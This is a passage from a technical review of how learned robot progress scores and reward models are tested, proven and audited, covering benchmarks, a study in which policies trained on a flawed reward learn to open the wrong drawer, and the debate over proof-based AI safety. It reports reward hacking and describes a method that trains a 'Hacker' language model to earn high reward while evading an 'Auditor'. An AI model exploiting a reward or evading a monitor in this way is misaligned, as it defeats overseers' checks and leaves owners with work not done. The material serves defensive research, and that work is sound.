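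Either figure applies only to cases drawn the same way as the samples. If Φ is wrong in a region that contains 0.05% of such cases, 3,000 samples have a 22% chance of missing it entirely. A policy rewarded by Φ can still learn to enter that region on every attempt.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a margin of error for an individual prediction instead of a rate of violations. Suppose an engineer has 99 robot attempts that the model did not train on and whose true progress is known. For each attempt, the engineer records the largest amount by which Φ overestimated progress, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. Say the 95th error is 0.12.

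If a new attempt comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than 0.12. This requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the attempts carries no information about their errors, so the new one could just as well have been among the original 99. It holds for any network and any shape of the error distribution.

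The 95% is an average over all attempts from that source. It does not apply separately to high-scoring attempts, whose scores are more likely to be overestimates. Wan and colleagues note that filtering attempts by score is enough to break exchangeability, because the selected attempts no longer come from the original pool.

Training a policy against the score breaks the coverage guarantee more severely. Suppose the original policy wrongly opens the upper drawer in 3% of attempts, and Φ overestimates progress by 0.95 in each of them. A margin of 0.12 can still cover 95% of attempts, because the wrong-drawer cases fall within the permitted 5%. But training rewards those cases. If it raised their share by 10.9 percentage points, the increase in wrong-object failures that Luo and colleagues observed, the same margin would cover at most about 86% of attempts, even with Φ unchanged.

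Some versions of conformal prediction allow for a limited change in the data, but the engineer has to know how large that change could be. Others update the margin as new outcomes arrive. According to Wan and colleagues, the guarantees of these updating methods hold only in the long run, which leaves time for a policy to exploit an error before the margin adjusts. The direct remedy is to freeze the policy, collect and label new attempts, and recalculate the margin. The new margin is valid for that policy, but the next round of training can invalidate it.

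## How reward models are audited by experiment

Since nobody can yet prove that a camera-based score is correct, developers test it on examples. In the least demanding tests, they check only that the score rises during a recording of a successful attempt. In the most demanding, they train a policy to raise the score and then examine what the policy learned to do.

### Scores that rise with time

The most common test is *Value-Order Correlation*, or VOC. The tester takes a recording of a successful attempt, has the model score n frames, and ranks the frames twice, once by score and once by time. If d_i is the difference between the two ranks of frame i, and no two scores are equal, then

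VOC = 1 − 6 × (d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and frame order is 1 if every later frame scores higher than every earlier one, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and about 0 if the scores are unrelated to time. Tan and colleagues report 0.953 for Robo-Dopamine.

VOC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score that rises steadily from 0.500 to 0.502 over a whole task can get a perfect VOC. Short errors also barely lower it. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and for five of them the forearm hides the drawer handle and Φ drops below its level in the previous twenty frames. VOC is still 0.985, although a reward based on changes in Φ would penalise the robot sharply for pulling correctly.

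Correctly lowering a progress score can reduce VOC much more. Wang and colleagues, whose progress model carries a memory from frame to frame, note that VOC can penalise a model for lowering its score during a mistake. Suppose true progress over eight frames is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, falls to 0.2 when the robot drops a part, then rises to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A model that gets every value right has a VOC of 0.67, while a model that outputs the elapsed time has a VOC of 1.

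Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by computing VOC only on clean successes. But in a clean success, progress and time rise together, so the test can't distinguish a model that tracks task progress from one that tracks only elapsed time. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to any benchmark that contains only steady successes.

Playing a recording backwards helps distinguish a model that measures progress from one that only tracks elapsed time. *RoboValue*, a benchmark with 2,792 test recordings of two-armed robots on 35 tasks, plays each successful recording forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. Scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second. The benchmark computes a rank correlation with the expected order in each half and averages the two. A model that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 forwards and −1 backwards, so its average is 0.

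| Model | VOC | Forwards, then backwards | Prefers the true instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 47% |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 70% |
| TOPReward (32 billion parameters) | 0.94 | 0.25 | 26% |
| Robo-Dopamine (8 billion parameters) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1% |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 29% |

TOPReward and Flora have almost the same VOC, but TOPReward does far worse once the video reverses. If it scored about 0.94 on the forward half, as in the ordinary test, it must have averaged about −0.43 on the backward half. Its progress score therefore tended to keep rising while the task was being undone. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in older general-purpose models. On one dataset, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 0.98 on forward video, but no general model in the comparison exceeded 0.76 on reversed video. GPT-6.1 Sol's result shows that newer models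 can do much better.

The backwards test still checks only the order of scores, so, unlike the cycle-sum tests described earlier, it can miss a drop that is too small.

The last column of the table shows how often a model passes a test of whether it uses the instruction. *RoboValue* keeps a successful video fixed and rewrites its instruction in four ways, changing the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A model passes if its score rises more over the video with the true instruction than with any of the four false ones. Robo-Dopamine almost never passes, because in most comparisons its score doesn't change at all with the instruction. It also receives a demonstration of the task, and *RoboValue* suggests that it relies on that instead.

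Robometer responds to the instruction, but poorly to the part that names the object. It preferred the true instruction in 85% of comparisons when the action changed but in only 54% when the object changed, and guessing would give about 50%. A developer could not detect this weakness from Robometer's VOC of 0.86.

A model can also have a high VOC and still miss failures. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) compares a set of NVIDIA models for labelling robot data, including the Flora reward model in the table, with general models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a VOC of 0.99 or higher on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. On 40 other recordings, in which people had judged every half-second step, it detected none of the steps they labelled as failures. Flora detected 53% of them, but also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures.

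### Agreement with people

A stricter audit compares the model's judgments with reference labels, which can cover failed and partly completed attempts. The table lists four sources of such tests.

| Source | Size | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | About 45,000 training episodes and 2,831 test episodes | People's ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer | Over a million trajectories for training, and a separate ranking test with 567 | Human and automatic labels |
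| ManiRewardBench | 130 tasks on four robot platforms | People's judgments |
| OpenGVL | Videos of robots and of people | The true order of the frames |

OpenGVL has no human labels, so it is another rank-order test. It is mainly useful for checking whether a model still works when the body in the video changes.

Leng and colleagues report that Flora's ratings on the RoboReward benchmark differ from people's by 0.40 points on average, compared with 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for the specialised model released with the benchmark. On the Robometer test, which requires ranking unfamiliar attempts by quality, GPT-6 Astra has the highest Kendall correlation, at 0.82, and Flora has 0.72. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties these scores mean that GPT-6 Astra orders 91% of pairs correctly and Flora 86%.

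Two models can have the same average error of 0.40 if one is off by one point on 40% of episodes and the other is off by four points on 10%. If the four-point errors are failures that received full marks, the second model would be much worse as a reward, even though the benchmark ranks the two equally.

Wan and colleagues list other information that an agreement rate leaves out. It does not show how often the human labels are wrong, which papers seldom report. It should also come with a confidence interval, since a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way with 100 clips but about 1 point with 2,831 episodes. Accuracy can vary with the kind of recording. In one system they discuss, the same model's accuracy differed by eight points between real videos and videos generated by a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras would show.

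Wan and colleagues also recorded which uses of a score each benchmark could justify. They covered the four sources above and RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures with questions and answers. In their account, all five provide evidence about filtering data, and some also about ranking policies, but none about using a score as a training reward.

### The success of the trained policy

A more direct test is to train a policy on the score and measure how often it completes the task. Tan and colleagues adapted Robo-Dopamine to a new task using one demonstration. Training with the resulting reward raised a policy's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or an hour of robot time.

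But policy success is weak evidence about the score itself because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it also depends on how the robot explores, how the researchers reset the scene, and which kind of policy they train. When the completion reward is correct, shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the score, so a high final success rate is weak evidence that Φ is accurate, though the speed of learning is more informative.

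A success rate also counts all failures equally. If a policy used to fail by missing the handle and now fails by opening the wrong drawer, its success rate does not change. The new failure may be much worse for the owner, because the robot does something nobody asked for.

### Training against a frozen reward model

In Wan and colleagues' terms, a training reward must have no exploitable region, meaning no set of situations that wrongly score high and that training could find, even if its average accuracy is high. A monitor that decides whether an action may go ahead must meet the same requirement and also be fast.

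In *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that low error in the reward does not guarantee low *regret*, the gap between the trained policy's true performance and the best possible. Suppose a score is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 test attempts, but gives 1 instead of 0 to an attempt that opened the wrong drawer. Its average error is 0.001. A policy that opens the wrong drawer every time earns the maximum score but never completes the task, so its regret is as large as it can be.

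*CriticHack* (Luo et al., October 2026) measured how such training affects robot policies on two tasks. In the drawer task, the robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A wrong-object failure occurs when the robot instead opens the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 millimetres further and leaves the middle one short of the target. In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a wrong-object failure occurs when it stacks a decoy cube that is either blue or nearly the same red.

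The policies first learned from demonstrations, then trained for 40 rounds of 126 attempts against a fixed reward model, Robometer. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and returned its estimated probability of success as the reward. The simulator recorded what actually happened, but Robometer had no access to that record. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policies for the same number of rounds on the simulator's measure of task completion.

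Before training, 17.2% of drawer attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes in percentage points over 512 fixed test scenarios.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

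The change in the last row is small enough to be noise. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. After the experiment was repeated with three more runs for each reward, policies trained with Robometer had 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than those trained on task completion, with a margin of 3.3. Only the reward differed, so it caused the increase.

Another problem is that Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this rule would have stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. A robot following the recipe would often stop with the wrong drawer open, as if it had finished.

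Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials for the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose in both groups, to 17.5% and 20.0%, so the success rate alone would have shown only an improvement.

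### Why an accuracy check missed the fault

The usual measure of how well a score separates successes from failures is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the initial policy's 512 drawer attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, it was 0.539.

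The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, such as never getting hold of a handle. Robometer separated successes from those other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

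Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer was responding to by rescoring the same kind of videos under different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", scores for successful drawer attempts fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the scores do depend on the type of task. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that opened the top one. The scores therefore reflected whether a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the correct drawer. This is consistent with Robometer's near-chance performance on changed objects in *RoboValue*.

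### Predicting the failure before training

A wrong-object failure can become more common without scoring higher than a success. This follows from a standard description of reward training, in which the policy can move only a limited distance from its starting point.

Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces a particular attempt τ, let π(τ) be the same probability for the trained policy, and let r(τ) be the attempt's score. Training then maximises

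(average of r under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The *KL divergence* in the second term is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the trained policy's attempts. It measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving.

At the best π, no small transfer of probability from one attempt to another can improve the total. Adding a little probability to attempt τ changes the total in proportion to

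r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β,

so this quantity must be equal for all attempts. Solving for π gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / M,

where M is the average of e^(r/β) over the initial policy's attempts. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its score.

Now group the attempts by outcome. When β is large, so that the policy moves only a little, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of attempts with outcome c is then multiplied by about

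1 + (average score of c − average score of all attempts) / β.

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. The score of a success matters only through its effect on that average.

In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Under the simplifying assumption that every attempt gets the average score for its type, and with β set to 1, the formula raises successes from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, while other failures fall from 69% to 58%.

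Luo and colleagues made the same calculation with the actual scores, choosing β to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. The calculation predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over eight training runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula is approximate here because it can only reweight what the initial policy already does, while training also produces new behaviour.

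They tested the formula more precisely in a restricted experiment where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each producing its own pattern of behaviour. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring attempts count for more than the averages. In one drawer run of this kind, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would make the fault obvious from the success rate.

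### A check that takes four steps

The formula gives a developer a way to test a reward model before using it for training:

1. Run the initial policy once in the evaluation scenarios.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

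In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so wrong-object failures are compared with the overall average. In the stacking task, the initial policy chooses a cube mostly by its position. If training changes the preferred position, wrong stacks replace correct ones or the reverse, so wrong stacks are compared with correct stacks.

Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. With the red cube in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes swapped places, the correct cube was in the higher-scoring position. Wrong stacks then disappeared, as predicted, and success reached 88%.

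The table lists all nine predictions. An asterisk marks the two that Luo and colleagues made after training, so only the other seven were forecasts. The re-rendered reward is a repair described below.

| Task and set-up | Reward | Prediction for wrong-object failures | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | Increase* | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | Increase | 14% to 26% |
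| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | Increase | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, different initial policy and layout | Robometer | Increase* | 17% to 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | No increase | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, red cube first, near-red decoy | Robometer | Increase | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, red cube second, near-red decoy | Robometer | No increase | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, red cube first, near-red or blue decoy | Robometer | No increase | 18% to 0% |
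| Stacking, red cube first, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | No increase | 20% to 0% |

The rise from 14% to 16% counts as a correct prediction because training on true task completion produced the same small change.

The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. On a real robot, a person could label that many attempts for the check by watching the videos. Luo and colleagues also applied the check to their 120 hardware trials with the initial policy. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged Robometer from real videos as well.

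### Changing the images instead of the model

When the check flags a reward, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures grew with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint they measured. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one made matters worse, because the difference ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

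Their repair works in simulation and needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator restores the recorded scene for each of the eight frames, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still shut, so the attempt gets a low score.

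On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points. In the stacking set-up where wrong stacks had reached 69%, there were now none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

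Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit comes from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. The initial drawer policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes it had also nudged another drawer. Training on the simpler rule cut successes to 25 of 512.

The repair only removes credit for moving the wrong object. It would not correct a high score for pulling the right drawer off its rails, and it requires training in a simulator that can reset individual objects.

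### Failures that nobody has named

The four-step check has a similar limit, because someone must decide in advance which kind of failure to look for, and the initial policy must already produce it. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 60% chance that 512 attempts contain no example, leaving no average to compare. The evidence so far covers two simulated tasks, one type of failure and one task on a real robot.

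Wan and colleagues propose a test that needs no list of failures. The developer scores the policy before and after training, using both the training reward model and a panel of models not used in training. If the training reward rises by 0.20 and the panel's score by 0.05, the panel's score supports a quarter of the gain, and the rest may come from the policy exploiting the training reward model.

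This works only if the panel doesn't have the same fault as the reward model used in training. In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. If it had been the panel for a policy trained on Robometer, the additional wrong-object failures would probably have looked like improvement in its scores.

Another approach is to train a model to search for faults. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this for reward models that score language models' answers. They train a language model, the "Hacker", to produce answers that score highly without being detected by a second network, the "Auditor". The Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuinely good answers, using the reward model's internal activations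 instead of its final score.

Beigi and colleagues select likely exploits from the Hacker's high-scoring answers, since not all of those answers are exploits. Each question has an answer that people preferred and one that they rejected, and the researchers record the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one in activation space. A Hacker answer counts as a likely exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer but the direction to it from the rejected answer is different. The researchers then train the Hacker and the Auditor in turn, using stored examples to keep the Auditor from forgetting old exploits.

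In the second stage, a new language model is trained on the original reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, so an answer with a high original reward but a low estimate receives little reward. Beigi and colleagues tested this method on three known faults: agreeing with users who are wrong, padding answers, and cheating on programming tests. Across three language models, the method reduced all three faults more than the other training methods tested, and answers were about as useful as with ordinary training, or more useful. An Auditor trained on one fault also helped against others.

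Beigi and colleagues' comparison with another adversarial method supports the concern about panels. That method looks for answers on which several reward models disagree, and it reduced agreement with mistaken users and cheating on tests much less than their own method did. They attribute this to biases that the reward models share because of their training data.

None of this work reports a similar audit for robot progress scores, and two obstacles are likely. The Auditor can detect an exploit only if the reward model's activations differ between exploits and good behaviour. If Robometer's activations are nearly the same whichever drawer is open, an Auditor would have little to learn from. A robot Hacker would also need thousands of attempts, which is practical mainly in simulation. Even with an audit, the Auditor stays fixed in the second stage, so a policy could find an exploit that the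 Hacker had missed.

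## Proof and audit applied to the same faulty scores

A task with five states is small enough to check completely by hand. Applying both proof and audit to it shows which faults each method finds and what a person has to supply first.

### A drawer task with five states

The robot has to open the middle drawer. The table gives each state's score and the moves available from it.

| State | Score Φ | Possible moves |
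|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Grasp the middle handle, or open the upper drawer |
| Handle grasped | 0.4 | Pull the drawer part open, or let go |
| Drawer part open | 0.7 | Pull it fully open, or push it back |
| Finished | 1 | None, because the episode ends |
| Wrong drawer open | 0.95 | Return to the start |

The faulty score is the 0.95 for opening the wrong drawer. Suppose the system gives a completion reward of 1 and ends the episode once Φ reaches 0.95, as Robo-Dopamine does. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing the task takes three moves and yields a return of 0.98, while opening the wrong drawer takes one move and yields 1. Opening the wrong drawer is therefore the best policy, and potential-based shaping would preserve it.

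A rank-order test on successful runs does not detect this fault, because those runs never visit the wrong drawer. The scores along such a run are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, which rise in order, so the test gives a perfect result.

### Checking every state

With V = 1 − Φ, strict positivity requires V to be above zero at every unfinished state. The score passes because the lowest value of V among these states is 0.05, at the wrong drawer. Φ is 0.95 there, so the score fails the stricter requirement that unfinished states score below the completion threshold of 0.95.

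The control decrease condition also fails at the wrong drawer. It requires every unfinished state to have some move that raises Φ. A move from the start raises Φ to 0.4, one from the grasped handle raises it to 0.7, and one from the part-open drawer raises it to 1. But the only move from the wrong drawer lowers Φ from 0.95 to 0, so that state is a false peak.

To fix this, the developer has to raise the start's score. Lowering only the wrong drawer's score would mean making it negative, because the only move from that drawer leads to the start, which already scores 0. The number of moves remaining is 3, 2, 1 and 0 along the correct route and 4 from the wrong drawer. Setting Φ to 1 minus a quarter of that number gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 along the correct route and 0 for the wrong drawer, and this score passes every check.

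The false-peak test can't replace the threshold test. If the robot could go from the wrong drawer to the finished state in one move, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1 and the control decrease condition would hold. The robot would still collect the completion reward with the wrong drawer open.

Both failures also depend on someone having listed the open wrong drawer as an unfinished state. If success were defined as "a drawer is open", that state would count as finished, and neither requirement would apply to it. The requirements also wouldn't apply if the state were left off the list.

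Defining task completion in a simulator can remove some of this burden. In the task from Luo and colleagues, any state with the middle drawer open by less than 54 millimetres automatically counts as unfinished. A search over the simulator's states could then find the wrong-drawer case even if nobody had thought of it, provided the state includes the upper drawer's position.

That definition also misses runs in which the robot opens both drawers, because those count as successes. Luo and colleagues therefore counted every run that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones. After training on Robometer, the share of such runs rose by 15.7 percentage points, while the share of wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. The difference comes from successful runs that opened the upper drawer. A verifier can't decide whether those runs should count as finished, because that depends on what the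 owner wants.

### Auditing 100 runs

Now suppose the developer runs the first policy 100 times and labels the results. There are 20 successes, 15 runs that end with the wrong drawer open, and 65 other failures with an average score of 0.2. The overall average is

(20 × 1 + 15 × 0.95 + 65 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.4725.

Wrong-drawer runs score 0.95, well above that, so the pre-training rule predicts that training will make them more common. Under its approximation for a small policy change, with β set to 1, they rise from 15% to 22% of runs while successes rise from 20% to 31%, so anyone tracking only the success rate would miss the problem.

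The accuracy check would also pass these scores. Every success scores 1 and every failure scores less, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. AUROC was also a poor predictor of wrong-object failures in real data. Across Luo and colleagues' restricted drawer experiments with Robometer, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the later change in those failures. The gap between the failures' average score and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with that change.

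The audit also needs a specification, which the labels provide. If the developer had marked each run only as a success or a failure, the 80 failures would average 0.34, below 0.4725, and the check would flag nothing. But a person watching the videos can notice the wrong drawer without having thought of it beforehand.

The developer should also score the runs with the reward that training will use. Suppose a better policy succeeds in 85 runs and opens the wrong drawer in the other 15. The average of Φ is then 0.9925, above the wrong drawer's 0.95, so a developer who checked only Φ would expect training to make the error rarer. But the completion reward is 1 for both outcomes, and the policy receives it sooner at the wrong drawer, so this reward does not discourage the error.

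The audit can still miss rare errors. If the first policy opened the wrong drawer in 1% of runs, a sample of 100 runs would have a 37% chance of including no example. The check over all five states finds the error however rarely the policy makes it.

### A loop that only the cycle-sum test finds

Suppose a pairwise progress model replaces the score. It outputs +0.4 for grasping the handle, −0.3 for letting go, and +0.3 for each of the two pulls. Grasping and then letting go nets +0.1. If the robot receives these outputs as reward, repeating that loop forever earns a discounted total of about 5.2, while finishing the task earns 0.99.

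On a successful run the outputs add up to 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so they pass the rank-order test. They also have the right sign for both forward and backward steps. The developer could build a score by comparing each state with the start, but along the correct route that score is 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. It never uses the output for letting go, so the Lyapunov conditions also hold along that route. The audit groups runs by outcome, so a robot that fumbles with the handle is counted with the other failures. If no run in the sample includes a second grasp of the handle, the audit has no evidence of the loop.

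The cycle-sum test needs one addition, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the nonzero result is a violation. Ji and colleagues describe such violations as common in models that compare pairs without a constraint forcing the outputs to add up.

This test requires no definition of success, so it cannot detect a score that rewards the wrong outcome. Under the original score, going to the wrong drawer and back gives +0.95 and −0.95, which sum to zero, so the score passes.

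### Which method finds which fault

The table extends the comparison to real systems.

| Fault | Method that finds it | States it covers | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls during good behaviour | Comparing scores along recordings | Recorded frames | The recorded behaviour makes progress | One model call per frame or clip |
| Score falls during good behaviour | Lyapunov proof | Every state in a region | Known equations of motion, a fixed policy and a small network | Seconds to hours for up to ten state variables |
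| Pairwise outputs reward a loop | Cycle-sum test | All loops among recorded states | Identical images mean identical states, and the robot can make the moves | 9,900 model calls for all ordered pairs of 100 states |
| Reward rule pays for loops or waiting | Comparing the code with the shaping theorem | Every state | A correct completion reward and one score per state | Reading the code |
| False peak | Control decrease condition | Every listed state, or a region with a proof | A correct list of unfinished states and possible moves | A few comparisons for a short list, much more for a region |
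| High score on an unfinished task | Threshold condition | Every listed state, or a region with a proof | A correct definition of "finished" and, for cameras, a description of possible images | Trivial for a short list, out of reach for unrestricted images |
| High score on an unfinished task | Pre-training audit | Runs of the first policy | The policy already makes the error, and someone labels it separately | 120 to 512 runs in the published studies |
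| High score that appears only during training | Fresh labels and models not used in training | Runs at each checkpoint | The other models don't share the fault | Repeated labelling and scoring throughout training |

### An order of checks

A wrong definition of success undermines most of the later results, so it makes sense to test the definition first. After that, checks that take little effort should come before those that take more.

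1. Define "finished" and try the definition on near misses, such as the wrong drawer, both drawers open, and a drawer off its rails. Measure how often the definition is wrong. Wan and colleagues describe a tool for attacking robot policies, Provael, that reports this figure for its own rule. The rule counted 2 of 50 runs as successful attacks when nobody had attacked the robot.
2. Read the reward code. Check the discount factor, the potential at the end of an episode, and what triggers the completion reward. If the reward is the score itself, it fails immediately.
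3. Score recordings forwards and backwards, include known setbacks, and repeat the test with instructions that name a different object.
4. If the model compares pairs, undo any scaling of its outputs and run the cycle-sum test.
5. Draw the task as a short list of states and moves, like the five above. Check the threshold and control decrease conditions using several recorded images of each state.
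6. Run the first policy, label each kind of failure separately, and score the runs with the actual training reward. If the audit flags a failure, change the reward before training.
7. Train in stages. After each stage, label a new sample in the same way and compare the model's error with its error before training. Wan and colleagues also recommend searching directly for failures that the model wrongly accepts.

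A formal proof over a continuous region belongs after step 5, if one is possible. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are smooth and that the system has only one resting state. The drawer task meets neither assumption, because contact forces change abruptly and a robot can come to rest with the wrong drawer open. A proof for this task would need a narrower region or a different method.

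When a proof isn't possible, a developer can still check every run against the definition of success. *Intent Formalization* (2026), on specifications for AI-written software, places such runtime checks between tests and proofs. On a robot, a sensor on each drawer could stop a run as soon as the wrong drawer moved. This would catch the error when it happened but wouldn't show beforehand that it was possible.

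### The dispute over proof-based safety

Researchers disagree more broadly about how much proof can do for AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three parts: a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *specification* of acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that provides a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

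Their best argument is that testers can miss serious failures, especially when something is searching for those failures. They note that OpenAI tested a version of ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. The argument applies well to progress scores, because training could turn an error that a 100-run audit missed into the policy's usual behaviour.

They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at level 2 and automated searches for failures at level 4. They consider a guarantee strong only from level 8, where the developer knows how much of the state space remains untested. A shared rank-order benchmark is at about level 2. The hand check of the five states is at level 10 because a person can follow the whole proof, but that rating holds only relative to the list of states and moves.

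In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about the programme he was directing at the British research funding agency, Dalrymple argues that a trusted proof checker is harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of this approach, describes a small example in which researchers extracted the algorithm that a network had learned for addition, rewrote it as a program, and proved that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The same method could in principle work on a progress score short enough to rewrite as a program.

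Critics reply that the risk lies in the world model and the specification. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather put that effort into listing possible dangers and examining them directly.

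The five-state task supports this objection. Once someone has written "unfinished" next to a score of 0.95, the fault is obvious and the proof adds almost nothing. The objection is weaker for a simulator with millions of states, where a one-line definition of success can classify states that nobody has thought of. A verifier may be able to check the scores of all these states, which are too many for a person to inspect.

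*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* supports the critics' case with the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. According to one analysis cited in the essay, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Similarly, a proof that a progress program follows its formula would not show that the drawer sensor works or that the formula describes the right task.

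Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They say a specification may have to be very accurate to hold up under optimisation. They also say learned rewards need much more work before they can serve as reliable specifications, partly because the training data often fit several different rewards. A proof that a policy succeeds therefore can't use a learned Φ to define success. In the five-state task, a correct proof could show that a policy always reaches a score of 0.95 even if the policy opens the wrong drawer every time.

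They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Developers can then include the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved for 100 steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.999^100, or about 90%. Justifying the 0.1% for a gripper on a handle would still take many physical trials. But audits rely on a comparable assumption, that later runs will resemble the sampled ones, and training against the score is likely to make it false.

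More recent work has brought the two sides closer. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, Ammann says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate that is much easier to check than to find. That advantage is limited for neural networks, because the check is co-NP-complete. The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, where much of the system being modelled is software.

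AI is also making some parts of verification easier than others. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes spending twelve years mainly on formal methods before turning to randomised testing, which found real bugs in software far too large to verify. He now expects AI to make many more proofs practical, because models can propose them and a conventional checker can reject the bad ones. But the checker can't detect a mistaken specification, and Donaldson doubts that AI will remove the basic limits on automatic verification, since it can't shrink a system's state space. For progress scores, AI may therefore help more with writing proofs than with covering every possible camera image.

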